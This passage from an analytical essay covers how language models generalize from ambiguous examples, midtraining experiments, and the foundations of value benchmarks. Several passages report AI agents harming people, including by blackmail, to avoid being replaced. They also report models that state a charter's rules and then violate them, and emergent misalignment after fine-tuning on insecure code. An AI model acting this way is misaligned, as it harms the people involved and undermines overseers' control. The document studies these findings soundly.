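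The differences between values also fit this explanation. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked each model to rate the values from 1 to 10 for distinctiveness and popularity. The odds that the model would predict by a value rose by about 25 per cent for every extra point of distinctiveness and fell by about 14 per cent for every extra point of popularity. A distinctive value such as respect for religion is presumably easier to spot in a description of an assistant. But people also differ on unusual commitments, so we would expect much the same pattern under the two-weight analysis. The researchers describe this part of their work as exploratory.

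The flat scores are harder to explain by poor visibility. Suppose that the learner in the illustration is 80 per cent sure of the value and 99 per cent sure of the style in every earlier example, and that its doubts about different examples are independent. Each choice then has a probability of 0.80 under the value rule and 0.99 under the style rule. Five choices would shift the odds towards style by a factor of about 3, and forty by about 5,000. The learner's score should therefore fall sharply as examples accumulate, but the models' scores fell by only 0.01. Perhaps the models had a single uncertainty, shared by all the examples, about which value was at stake, and this would not compound. Or perhaps extra examples made the value easier to identify, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Researchers could find out by asking models to name the user's value after 5, 20 and 40 examples.

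### Reasoning and instructions

Reasoning before answering lowered the DVGR from 0.30 to 0.25, with a significant drop in seven of the nine models. If the models had followed the style out of carelessness, time to think might have raised the score. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that the rationales often mentioned the shallow features, and suggest that writing them down made the models rely on them more. Reasoning may also have made the models commit more firmly to a mild lean towards style, which would lower the score without changing which answer seemed more likely. Neither explanation implies that the original answers were mistakes, because a reasoner with no evidence for the value rule has no reason to move towards it.

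The instruction to go by values told the models not to rely on shallow preferences and, in a conflict, to "defer to the user's underlying values". A model given this instruction no longer has to decide which rule the record supports, and a reasonable prior for style no longer justifies predicting by style. Yet the DVGR rose only to 0.33. Six models improved significantly, but the best of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached only 0.44.

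Poor visibility alone cannot explain these scores either. A model that understood the instruction and knew which feature was shallow, but could not recognise values at all, would have to guess and would score about 0.5. If it recognised the values correctly 80 per cent of the time and acted on what it saw, it would score 0.8. A score of 0.33 means that style still affected the answers after the models were told to ignore it. This is the best evidence in the benchmark that they failed at something.

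It is less certain that the models failed to follow a clear instruction. The instruction did not specify which features counted as underlying values, although Ashkinaze and colleagues hold that it left no ambiguity about the objective. In the legal example, one option includes a statement that frequent updates may help to prevent problems, and describes this as transparency. A model could reasonably have taken transparency for one of the user's values. The people who sorted values from tastes for the benchmark first read definitions and examples of each, whereas the models had to draw the distinction themselves. The researchers also report no test that combined the instruction with step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped a model work out what the instruction covered.

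A more decisive test would state the user's value and then offer a swapped pair. If a model were told that the user preferred avoiding harm to correcting errors, and instructed to choose by that value, but still picked the assistant with frequent updates, it would be hard to deny that it had erred.

Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, came close to such a test. They studied six models that judge which of two responses a user would prefer. Each prompt included a profile of the user, with around 200 statements about values, based on the World Values Survey, and four about style. The researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 always chose correctly when given just the relevant facts, so the values were recognisable in the text. When one response matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, and the prompt prioritised neither, all six models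 favoured style. On average, they chose by style about 33 percentage points more often than by value, so they chose by value only about a third of the time. The bias remained when the researchers cut the profile to four statements of each kind.

The profile stated both preferences, so these models did not have to infer them from confounded choices, and their lean towards style cannot come from a failure to discover the value. Still, the lean isn't clearly an error, because a profile that lists two preferences does not show which one the user would give up. When the prompt gave an order of priority, the models became more accurate, but even the best reached no more than about 75 per cent with the full profile, compared with over 99 per cent with only the relevant statements.

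In this study, step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4.1 mini 5 to 6 per cent more accurate when the profile included the user's values. In the Deep Value Benchmark, the same model scored 0.23 without reasoning and 0.21 with it, a difference that was not significant. Reasoning may help a model apply a value it already knows more than it helps the model find one in a record of choices. But the two studies differ in many other ways, and reasoning did not help two of the four models that could use it in the study by Ghate and colleagues.

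### What people would have done

No published result shows how people do on the confounded task. Ashkinaze and colleagues recruited human participants for three studies, but none asked them to read a list of confounded choices and predict the choice from a swapped pair. In the study most like the main test, participants already knew which value the user preferred. Their 91 per cent accuracy measures how well they could apply a known value, so it isn't comparable to the models' 0.30.

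People might do much better than the models, or they might also notice the frequent updates first, as the models seem to have done, and score about the same. The missing experiment would be easy to run, since the prompts already exist. Even a human score of 0.7 would show only that the models generalize differently from people, unless there were another reason to treat people's guesses as correct.

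No one can check the predictions against the users' later choices either, because the users are fictional. The researchers fixed each user's record so that value and taste always went together, but that procedure doesn't determine what the user would choose from a swapped pair. The benchmark's questions therefore have no correct answers in the forecasting sense.

Ashkinaze and colleagues concede part of this. They write that it is not always reasonable for a model to predict the value-aligned choice, since values are subtler than tastes and do not always guide what people do. They don't expect a good model to score 1, and they suggest that differences between models, or changes over time, may be more useful than the raw scores. They also call the perfect confound a worst case and say the cause of the low scores is unclear. Elsewhere, however, they treat the same scores as a sign that systems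 may be learning surface patterns instead of the values behind people's choices. The scores show that these models tended to predict by style when they had no evidence against it. To show that the models misread the user, we would need evidence that users like these usually choose by value.

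## Does the generalization come from the examples or from what the learner already knows?

The records in the Deep Value Benchmark were equally consistent with choosing by value and choosing by style, so something else must have led the nine models to favour style. It might have been their earlier training, or how easily they recognised each feature. Ashkinaze and colleagues used existing models without changing them, so they could not tell which. A more direct experiment is to give copies of one model different earlier training, train them all on the same ambiguous examples, and compare what they do in new cases.

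### Two explanations for the same cheeses

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model. Developers usually pretrain a model on a huge body of general text and then fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want. Li and colleagues added a stage between the two, called midtraining, in which the model learned to predict documents about how it was meant to behave and why. Another language model had written these documents, which discussed the contents of a Model Spec, a developer's description of how a model should behave.

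The fine-tuning examples were chats in which the assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. An assistant with these preferences may like whatever is cheap and easy to find, may like things associated with American culture, or may just like cream cheese. Li and colleagues wrote two Model Specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They midtrained two copies of the model, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese chats.

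Li and colleagues then asked the copies questions unrelated to cheese. The copy with the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The copy with the pro-American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. These results are averages over four training runs. As a control, Li and colleagues trained other models on the same documents and on general chat data, but without the cheese examples. Those models showed the values less strongly, so the cheese examples strengthened the values even though they fitted both explanations.

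However, the two values had separate tests. A model can like cheap paintings and also hold pro-American opinions, so high scores on both tests don't show which value it would favor when the two conflict. A choice between a cheap imported car and an expensive American one would test that.

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a test in which an AI agent can harm people to avoid being replaced. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent in one larger model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another.

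### Whether the documents changed what the examples taught

Documents about American values might make a model more pro-American whatever examples it is trained on afterwards. The model would then have learned the value from the documents, and the cheese examples would be irrelevant. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) call this spillover in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. They reran the cheese experiment on six models to separate spillover from the possibility that the documents change what a model learns from the examples.

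Their measure compares the effect of the documents with and without the cheese examples. If T is how strongly a model shows the value, the measure is

[T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese)] − [T(documents, no cheese) − T(no documents, no cheese)]

For example, suppose the affordability documents raise the share of cheap choices from 40 to 60 per cent in models that never see the cheese chats, and from 45 to 80 per cent in models that do. The measure is then 35 − 20, or 15 percentage points. If the documents added 20 points in both cases, the measure would be zero, and there would be no evidence that they had changed what the model learned from the cheese chats.

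| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | **+0.160** |
| Gemma | **+0.115** | +0.043 (marginal) |
| OLMo | −0.008 | **+0.092** |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | **+0.199** | +0.010 |
| Granite | **+0.084** | **+0.062** |

Six of the twelve figures, shown in bold, are clearly significant, and none is significantly negative, so the documents do seem to affect what some models learn from the examples. But the effect is small and inconsistent. Llama shows it for only one value, and Mistral Nemo only for the other. In three models, the pro-American documents produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese chats than with them.

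The rerun was only approximate, because Li and colleagues had not released all their data and scoring code, and Baines and colleagues trained each model once instead of four times. Their results make it risky to treat the cheese result as typical, but they don't refute the original experiment.

### Crews, a charter and the price

Baines and colleagues got a much larger effect in a setting they invented, where an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. The clerk could either follow a charter or maximise profit by hiring the cheapest crew. The charter requires the clerk, for example, to match a crew's skill to the difficulty of the voyage and to give priority to crews that have had fewer voyages that year. It never mentions cost, so the researchers could adjust the prices to make the two approaches pick the same crew or different ones.

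The researchers midtrained each copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on documents about clerks who follow the charter, documents about clerks who maximise profit, or unrelated text. They then fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 assignments. In one version of the fine-tuning data, both rules gave the same answer every time. In two others, the researchers replaced 164 of the assignments (2 per cent) with cases where the rules gave different answers and the example followed one of them. For test cases where the charter's crew and the cheapest crew differed, the table gives the percentage in which the model chose each, in that order.

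| Documents | Before the examples | Ambiguous examples only | 164 examples favour profit | 164 examples favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 33 / 14 | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| Unrelated text | 16 / 7 | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
| About profit | 19 / 30 | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

(In the remaining cases the model chose some other crew or gave no usable answer.)

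When all the examples were ambiguous, the documents determined the outcome. After training on the same 8,192 assignments, one copy followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and another chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. The copy that had read neither set of documents leaned towards profit, so ordinary pretraining, or the relative difficulty of the two calculations, had also influenced its choices.

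The ambiguous examples also had an effect: they taught the copies the task and got them to commit to an answer. Before fine-tuning, the copies with relevant documents tended towards the expected choice, but they often chose some other crew or failed to answer in a usable form. Similarly, the forty choices in the running example nearly ruled out a user who picks at random, but they didn't help distinguish a preference for value from a preference for style.

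In the last two columns, 2 per cent of the examples undid much of what 190 million tokens of midtraining had achieved, because only those examples could distinguish the two rules and all of them favoured the profit rule. If each profit-seeking assignment is nine times as probable under the profit rule as under the charter, two of them turn odds of 9 to 1 for the charter into 9 to 1 against it. A learner who still followed the charter after 164 of them would be ignoring the evidence. When the researchers used equal numbers of distinguishing examples for each rule, 10 per cent of the examples either way, both sets of documents lost influence.

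This doesn't help a developer who accidentally let a few mislabelled examples into the training data. The developer might not even notice, because in conversation the copy that now chose the cheapest crew knew the charter and endorsed it about as readily as the copy that followed the charter.

Midtraining on the documents can make a model's behaviour harder to change through fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues repeated the safety experiment with 2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples rewritten to oppose the Model Spec. The rate of harmful actions in the midtrained Qwen2.5-32B rose from 6 to 31 per cent, compared with 65 per cent in the model without midtraining.

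The effect also depends on the model and on the training method. After fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters chose the cheapest crew about four times in five, whichever documents it was midtrained on. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct answers instead of showing it correct ones, gave a different result from fine-tuning on the same kind of ambiguous assignments. Without step-by-step reasoning, models with and without the charter documents both came to prefer the cheapest crew. When the models could reason first, the one with the charter documents often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoted them word for word, and then hired the cheapest crew anyway.

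### Descriptions and worked cases

In these experiments, about half of the documents about the charter worked through particular assignments rather than only explaining the charter. Because nobody told the models that wrote them to avoid conflicts between the charter and the price, some probably described a clerk rejecting the cheapest crew. Such a document is a separating case, so the model's "background" may have included the evidence that the fine-tuning examples lacked.

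Baines and colleagues tested the effect of the worked cases by replacing them with the same amount of general description. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the full set of documents raised the rate of following the charter after ambiguous fine-tuning from 22 to 65 per cent. Description alone raised it only to 37 per cent, about a third of the gain. For the documents about profit, the replacement made almost no difference.

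Another test used fine-tuning examples that always followed the charter when it conflicted with profit. These examples were still ambiguous because only five of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew ever affected the answer, so a model could learn the whole charter or just those five rules. In cases that depended on the other two, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53 per cent of the time with the charter documents and 19 per cent without them. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters chose correctly 37 per cent of the time with the documents and 26 per cent without them.

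Baines and colleagues then replaced the worked cases of those two rules with descriptions. They report that the gain from midtraining was "reduced by a factor of" 0.73 for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma, which could mean either the share of the gain that was lost or the share that remained. GLM's gain fell from 34 percentage points to about 9 on the first reading or about 25 on the second, and Gemma's fell from 11 to about 7 on the first or about 4 on the second. On both readings, the models learned less from descriptions than from worked cases.

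Fine-tuning can even weaken a rule that it never contradicts. The same researchers invented a programming language, "Python 4", with rules such as writing AND and OR in capitals, and midtrained models on documents about it. They then fine-tuned the models on programs that illustrated only half of the rules. The largest model followed the other half 75 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, 68 per cent after 256 training examples and 50 per cent after 1,024. Perhaps the models treated the absence of those rules from the programs as evidence against them, as a learner might when it expects a teacher to choose helpful examples. They may also have forgotten the documents.

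An explanation can go into the examples instead. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Anthropic's Claude models from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved well, but this reduced the rate of harmful actions only from 22 to 15 per cent. With transcripts in which the assistant also discussed its ethics and values more often, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

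The good behaviour was the same in both sets, but the transcripts with reasons were less ambiguous. Refusing to blackmail someone fits both the rule "care about the people involved" and the rule "decline when the situation looks like this one". An assistant that explains its concern for the people involved gives the learner evidence for the broader rule. So this result doesn't show that what the learner already knows matters more than the examples, because Kutasov and colleagues improved the examples.

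The researchers got a similar result with a tenth as much text, using conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The model trained on these conversations also did best on a broader audit of misaligned behaviour. They concluded that training directly on cases like the test had improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on the held-out audits. A model that had learned only to recognise such cases would show the same pattern.

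### How far the training carries

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large, carefully made set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a less encouraging experiment. The researchers trained one version of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the aligned action in some situation. They trained a second version on documents about AIs that choose the misaligned action, and gave a third version neither set. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training.

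On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions ranked as expected. On more realistic conversations, the two versions midtrained on extra documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version without them. On one benchmark, the version midtrained on documents about misbehaving AIs did better than the one midtrained on documents about good AIs. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, the three versions' average scores were indistinguishable. The researchers suggest that midtraining on documents about alignment may have made the topic more prominent for the model, whether the AIs in them behaved well or badly.

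The two laboratories used different documents, models and later training, so their results don't contradict each other. Anthropic's documents included explanations of one character, whereas OpenAI's described unrelated AIs in fictional situations, which may make a model less likely to apply the lesson to itself. Later training can also remove the effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), the advantage from training on documents about a value disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction-following. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

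This may be partly because models learn facts and preferences differently. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, fine-tuning on liberal or conservative conversations shifted models' answers most on direct political questions and less on more distantly related ones, but it also affected a separate task that measured gender bias. Training on documents about factory farming, the gig economy or unnecessary medical treatment changed what models said about those subjects but not how they acted on related tasks. A model may therefore know that clerks follow the charter without following it when acting as a clerk.

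### Narrow training that spreads too far

Sometimes the opposite happens, and a model learns a much broader rule than anyone intended. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code became misaligned in areas unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. Other researchers got similar results by training models on risky financial advice and on examples of cheating on tasks. In later work on what they called weird generalization, Betley and colleagues trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to act as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

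These are also cases of confounded evidence. Every insecure program fits both "write insecure code" and "be the kind of assistant that means harm". Every old bird name fits both a rule about birds and a rule about the period. The broader rules are not absurd, since someone who keeps handing over dangerous code without a warning may well be malicious. But they come from associations the models already had, since a list of bird names contains nothing about steam engines or Queen Victoria.

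In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) tried to predict such a spread. Terry fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on about a hundred examples each. In one set the assistant's favourite teams came from the American South, and in the other they came from coastal states. If the models generalized from these regions' political associations, the southern copy should have become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

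Both copies did change their political answers, but not in that way. On nine questions with a scale from 0 to 9, the copies' answers were usually similar to each other and different from the original model's. Both expressed more support for the right to bear arms, usually a conservative position, and for abortion rights, usually a liberal one. The original model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 with near certainty, while the fine-tuned copies occasionally gave 1. When Terry asked the copies to explain their more extreme ratings, some responses defended the rating, some said another number had been intended, and one was a sentence about taco ingredients.

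The spread was real, but "sports preferences changed the model's politics" may be a misleading description of it. The original model usually denies having opinions, and training on a hundred blunt answers may have taught the copies to express some. The copies may also have become less coherent, which would scatter their ratings without giving them any political outlook. Training a copy on favourite colours instead would help show whether the spread depends on sport.

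Even well-known results about how learned traits spread depend on details that seem unimportant. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* re-examined seven experiments in which models learned pairs of traits. In several, an irrelevant instruction during training made misalignment spread less to tests without that instruction. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice in the role of a chess player became less misaligned in other areas, although it still learned to give bad advice. But when models learned to answer mathematics problems in Spanish and in capitals, irrelevant instructions made the traits spread more.

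A small mismatch between the training and test prompts can have the same effect. Models trained on insecure code with Qwen's standard opening instruction showed less misalignment when tested with "You are a helpful assistant" than models that had the same instruction both times. They may have learned to misbehave mainly when the prompt resembles the ones from training. An evaluator who tests only with a different prompt would conclude that the training had barely generalized. Most of these comparisons use a single training run and fairly weak models, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

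### From what a model infers to what it should infer

The experiment with the crews leaves little doubt that a model's background can decide which rule it extends from ambiguous examples. This is a claim about causes, and all five views can accept it. Relativists expected it because they think evidence supports a generalization only relative to what the learner brings to it. Realists can accept it too. If two chemistry students learn from different textbooks and one textbook is wrong, they will draw different conclusions from the same crystal, and a realist will say that only one student has the facts that justify the conclusion.

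The result is harder to reconcile with the view that the simplest rule is always the correct one. The examples and the starting model were the same, so no fixed ranking of the charter rule and the profit rule by length would predict both outcomes. One could instead measure a rule's length given the documents the learner was already trained on. The charter rule would then be short for a model trained on many charter documents, but only because those documents determine what counts as simple.

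The view that the person's intention fixes the correct generalization seems to fit the cheese experiment best. Li and colleagues wanted one copy to care about affordability and the other to favour America, and each copy moved in the intended direction. But the copies learned the intention from the documents, because the cheese chats were identical. None of these experiments varied how bad a mistake would be, so they provide little evidence for or against the view that values and the consequences of error should decide.

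These models were acquiring their own preferences, not predicting a user's, so before training there was no fact about what the finished model would like that a generalization could get right or wrong. "Correct" can mean only that the training material supports the generalization, or that somebody wants the model to adopt it.

There is a good argument for a stronger claim, that background also determines what a learner *should* infer. The cheese chats support affordability and America equally, so any reason to prefer one must come from the learner's background. People judge one another this way. If Ann's sister tells you that Ann buys cream cheese because it is cheap, you should expect Ann to look for a cheap car, and it would be bad reasoning to predict that she will insist on an American one. Someone who has heard a different explanation should make a different prediction. It would be odd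 to judge a language model's inferences without considering what it has read.

But much of what influences a model's generalization gives it no reason to generalize that way. Playing the role of a chess player, or being trained with reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning, changes how far harm spreads from bad medical advice to other areas, but neither gives the model information about whether it should spread. If everything that shaped an inference counted as background, and background made inferences correct, every model would generalize correctly, including the one that quoted the charter and then hired the cheapest crew.

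A defender can reasonably answer that only beliefs relevant to the question should count. But then the experiments alone don't establish the claim. They show which changes in training alter the outcome, and someone still has to judge which of those changes gave the model a reason.

A learner's relevant beliefs can also be bad. Suppose someone midtrains a model on thousands of documents in which clerks take bribes and call it good business, then fine-tunes it on assignments where the crew that pays the bribe is also the best one. The model will probably learn to choose crews that pay bribes, even when they aren't the best. A thorough relativist may say that the model's background supports this generalization, and that critics are judging it from a different background. Most people would say that the model should never have had that background, and that following from planted falsehoods doesn't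 make a conclusion sound.

In the insecure-code experiments, a model might reasonably infer that whoever wrote the code was malicious, but it doesn't follow that the model should be malicious too. Someone who reads a con artist's letters may learn a lot about how con artists think, and may have less reason to imitate the letters as they understand them better. Fine-tuning obscures the difference between understanding and imitating because it teaches a model to produce the examples as its own words.

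A more plausible claim is that a learner should extend the rule its background supports if it has good reason to trust that background. Ann's sister probably knows why Ann buys cream cheese. But Li and colleagues wrote both explanations of the cheese preferences themselves, and neither was truer than the other before training began. They counted each copy's answers as a success because those answers matched the explanation they had chosen for that copy.

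## How can an evaluator justify the answer key?

Every evaluation needs an answer key, the rule by which the evaluator counts a response as correct. Li and colleagues could say exactly where their standards of success came from because they had written them, but evaluators often say little about the source of theirs. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes how tests of language models around 2021 often assumed a "correct" response that rested on unstated cultural or institutional standards. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings and concludes that no benchmark is neutral, because technical and normative decisions are always intertwined.

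An answer key can be good even if it depends on a value judgement. Driving examiners fail candidates who endanger cyclists, and few people would want them to be neutral about cyclists' safety. But an examiner can explain what the judgement is and why it matters on the road, and an evaluator of language models should be able to explain theirs too.

### Which values, and why "deep"?

The Deep Value Benchmark builds in several normative priors, or assumptions about what ought to matter. One is its list of values. Ashkinaze and colleagues took six of the seven duties on Ross's list and five of the ten values in Schwartz's theory. They dropped Ross's duty of gratitude because it was unclear what a grateful assistant would do. They dropped Schwartz's five personal values, such as independence, pleasure and achievement, because they wanted values that concern how others should behave.

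These are sensible reasons, but the two sources had different purposes. Ross listed what people ought to do, while Schwartz described what people in many cultures care about. Many moral philosophers would deny that conformity, one of Schwartz's values, is a duty. Adapting the duties to AI also changed some of them. For Ross, self-improvement meant improving one's own virtue or intelligence. In the benchmark it became "An Agent should improve itself", which sounds more like a product feature than a user's moral conviction.

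The values missing from the benchmark's list affect which preferences count as mere tastes. A lawyer who wants few updates from an assistant may care about independence, which Schwartz counts as a basic value. Since independence isn't on the list, a model that predicts this lawyer's choice from the number of updates gets no credit for finding a value.

The label "deep" is another normative prior. Ashkinaze and colleagues defend it mainly by citing Frankfurt, treating deep values as second-order desires, or things people want to want. They add that disagreements about such values tend to involve blame, and that these values are often central to a person's identity. But people can also endorse a taste, as the legal translator did, and the benchmark labels fairness "deep" even when someone asks for it only out of habit.

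### What the ratings of shallowness establish

Ashkinaze and colleagues checked the label with American crowdworkers. A language model had proposed the tastes, and 38 pairs remained after the researchers removed duplicates. Twenty-eight people each rated 20 pairs, some of values and some of tastes. On a scale from −2 (deep value) to +2 (shallow preference), the values averaged −0.98 and the tastes 0.34, so raters placed the values clearly on the deep side but the tastes only slightly on the shallow side. Excluding midpoint ratings, the raters agreed with the researchers' classification 70 per cent of the time overall and about 90 per cent on the items the researchers kept.

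The 90 per cent figure somewhat overstates the agreement, because the researchers used the same ratings to select the items. They kept only tastes whose average rating fell on the shallow side, then picked the twenty that another group had rated as most neutral and widely applicable. Suppose seven people rate each pair by tossing a coin. Among the pairs that a majority calls shallow, about 66 per cent of the ratings will be "shallow", even though nobody had an opinion. Coin tossing alone wouldn't produce 90 per cent, and some of the improvement is real because the researchers discarded ambiguous items, but it would take ratings from a new group to show how much.

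The raters had also read a definition of the distinction, with examples such as preferring blue Skittles to red ones and wanting to be just. So the ratings show that people who know how the researchers draw the distinction can mostly draw it the same way. This matters because a benchmark would be useless if nobody else could apply the distinction it was based on.

It doesn't follow that a predictor should go by the value. Suppose a customer has always ordered the dish that is both healthy and cheap, and it is no longer available. People could probably agree on which dishes on the menu are healthy and which are cheap, but their agreement wouldn't help a waiter guess what the customer will order today.

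Another thirteen raters answered a question closer to what a forecaster needs to know. They guessed whether people would be evenly split over each taste or would mostly prefer one side. But the researchers didn't ask them the same question about the values, so their answers can't show whether people differ more over values or over tastes.

### Open and smuggled assumptions

The test requires a forecast of what the user would choose. Ashkinaze and colleagues care about the forecast because they want assistants to serve people well, but predicting people's choices is different from serving them well. In their opening example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, and by coincidence these doctors all specialise in family medicine. An assistant that learned only the specialty could steer the patient away from other doctors who explain things well. The example is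 persuasive because the reader learns from the word "coincidence" why the patient made these choices, while the assistant sees only the choices.

The evaluator also has to decide whom the assistant should serve. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that alignment is always relative to a principal, a person or group that a system acts for or affects. The same system can therefore be well aligned with one principal and badly aligned with another. The solicitor who pastes an assistant's text into letters wants formal prose, while the clients who receive them may care more that the letters do no harm. A low score is neither good nor bad until the evaluator says whose interests count.

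The forced choice is also a normative prior, because it assumes that a learner should commit to an answer. In one of the benchmark's human studies, participants could answer "unsure" and did so in only 3 of 200 trials, but they already knew which value the user preferred. The models had less information and could not answer "unsure".

The researchers describe scores under 0.5 as below chance, which suggests that the models do worse than guessing. But when nobody knows the right answers, 0.5 is only how often a coin flip would pick the value, not how often it would be right.

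An evaluator can make a normative assumption openly by presenting it as a value judgement, so that readers who reject it can see which conclusions they need not accept. Using a word such as "deep" or "correct" as a description, then reporting the judgement as a finding, hides the assumption. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) warns that unstated assumptions can make socially contingent judgements look universal. It recommends stating what is being aligned, to what, for whom and on which assumptions, but acknowledges that this won't settle which values ought to govern a system.

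One way to find a hidden assumption is to reverse the names. Other researchers could publish the same data as the "Personal Taste Benchmark", with a "taste fidelity rate" of 0.70, and report that models mostly respect what users like but still impose moral readings on 30 per cent of choices. If this version seems as well supported as the original, the original conclusion depends on the choice of names. Ashkinaze and colleagues define their values, defend the distinction and say exactly how they calculate the score, but they don't separately argue that a model ought to extend the value when the evidence fits both the value and a taste.

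### Is there anything to be right about?

Some critics see a more basic problem than unstated assumptions. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue that nobody could build a benchmark for whether an AI system is ethical. In an ordinary benchmark, each item has an answer that researchers treat as the ground truth, such as the label "chair" for a photograph of a chair. Researchers looking for a moral equivalent have often used dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. But philosophers devised these cases to examine why some acts might be permissible, not to supply a correct option for a machine to match. LaCroix and Luccioni add that marking one option as correct requires a contested assumption about whether ethics is objective.

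The complaint continues in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which reports that critics call assigning fixed labels to moral cases a category error that obscures the plurality of values. In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) point out more narrowly that researchers have good data on what people value but no shared record of what each moral theory requires in particular cases.

This criticism doesn't require moral scepticism. Even if every dilemma has a true answer, an evaluator can't look it up. The criticism also applies to the Deep Value Benchmark, but the answers missing there are facts about what users would choose. An evaluator could find out whether real users would take the harm-avoiding assistant by offering them the choice, but the benchmark's users are fictional. A moral ground truth would matter only for the further claim that a model ought to favour the value.

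An evaluator can declare a standard and objectively measure how well a model meets it, even though choosing the standard was a value judgement. For example, a publisher may decide to use British spelling. Only that decision makes "colour" better than "color", but once the publisher has decided, a proofreader who lets "color" through has made a mistake, and anyone can count such mistakes.

Kierans and colleagues define two tasks. In the first, a model predicts how a given population π would judge a moral question *q*. The standard for its prediction is the distribution P(*j* | *q*, π), where *j* is a judgement. In the second, the model derives a judgement from the principles of a stated theory and gives a valid justification. A model could do well at one task and badly at the other, since a population may disagree with the theory.

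*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a declared standard. Three people judged each of 500 moral cases, and the researchers compared models with the majority, which they call a pragmatic comparison point and not moral ground truth. Three leading models agreed with the majority about 88 or 89 per cent of the time. The researchers also compared the moral principles that people and models gave as reasons. For everyday moral cases, they measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that both judges chose by the number that either chose. Overlap was low even between two people, averaging 0.42, and lower still between a person and a model, averaging 0.35. A model can therefore match the answer key without having reached the answer in the way the evaluator had in mind.

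When an evaluator declares a standard, the results support conclusions only relative to that standard. The proofreader's count shows that a manuscript departs from the house style, not that it is badly written. A score of 0.30 shows that models rarely meet the value standard, but a reader who doesn't share that standard has no reason to be disappointed. It is easy to leave out the standard when repeating the score. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how one automated scoring service became the accepted measure of toxic language despite its known biases.

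### Steps that do not join up

People have long drawn conclusions from educational test scores that the scores don't support. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) draws on two theorists of educational testing, Michael Kane and Samuel Messick. They treat validity as a property of a proposed interpretation and use of a score, not of the test itself. For example, a reading test may be valid for deciding which children need help with reading but not for deciding which are lazy. Kane sets out the argument for an interpretation as a series of inferences and assumptions, and requires stronger evidence for more ambitious claims. Messick considers several kinds of evidence, including how people arrive at their answers, how scores relate to other measures and what happens when institutions use the scores.

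AI benchmarks often lack such an argument. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that more than half used a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all, and nearly half had no reported validation. Ashkinaze and colleagues did better, with published definitions and three human studies.

But good evidence for each step may still not support the conclusion, because the steps may not connect. Reynolds writes this as

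Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Even if inferences C₁ and C₂ are each warranted, making C₁ and then C₂ may not be. Reynolds proposes a "projectibility audit" to find the gaps between inferences. Goodman called a rule projectible if people may properly extend it to new cases. For the start and end of each inference, the evaluator records the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If the end of one inference differs from the start of the next in any of these, the evaluator needs further evidence to connect them.

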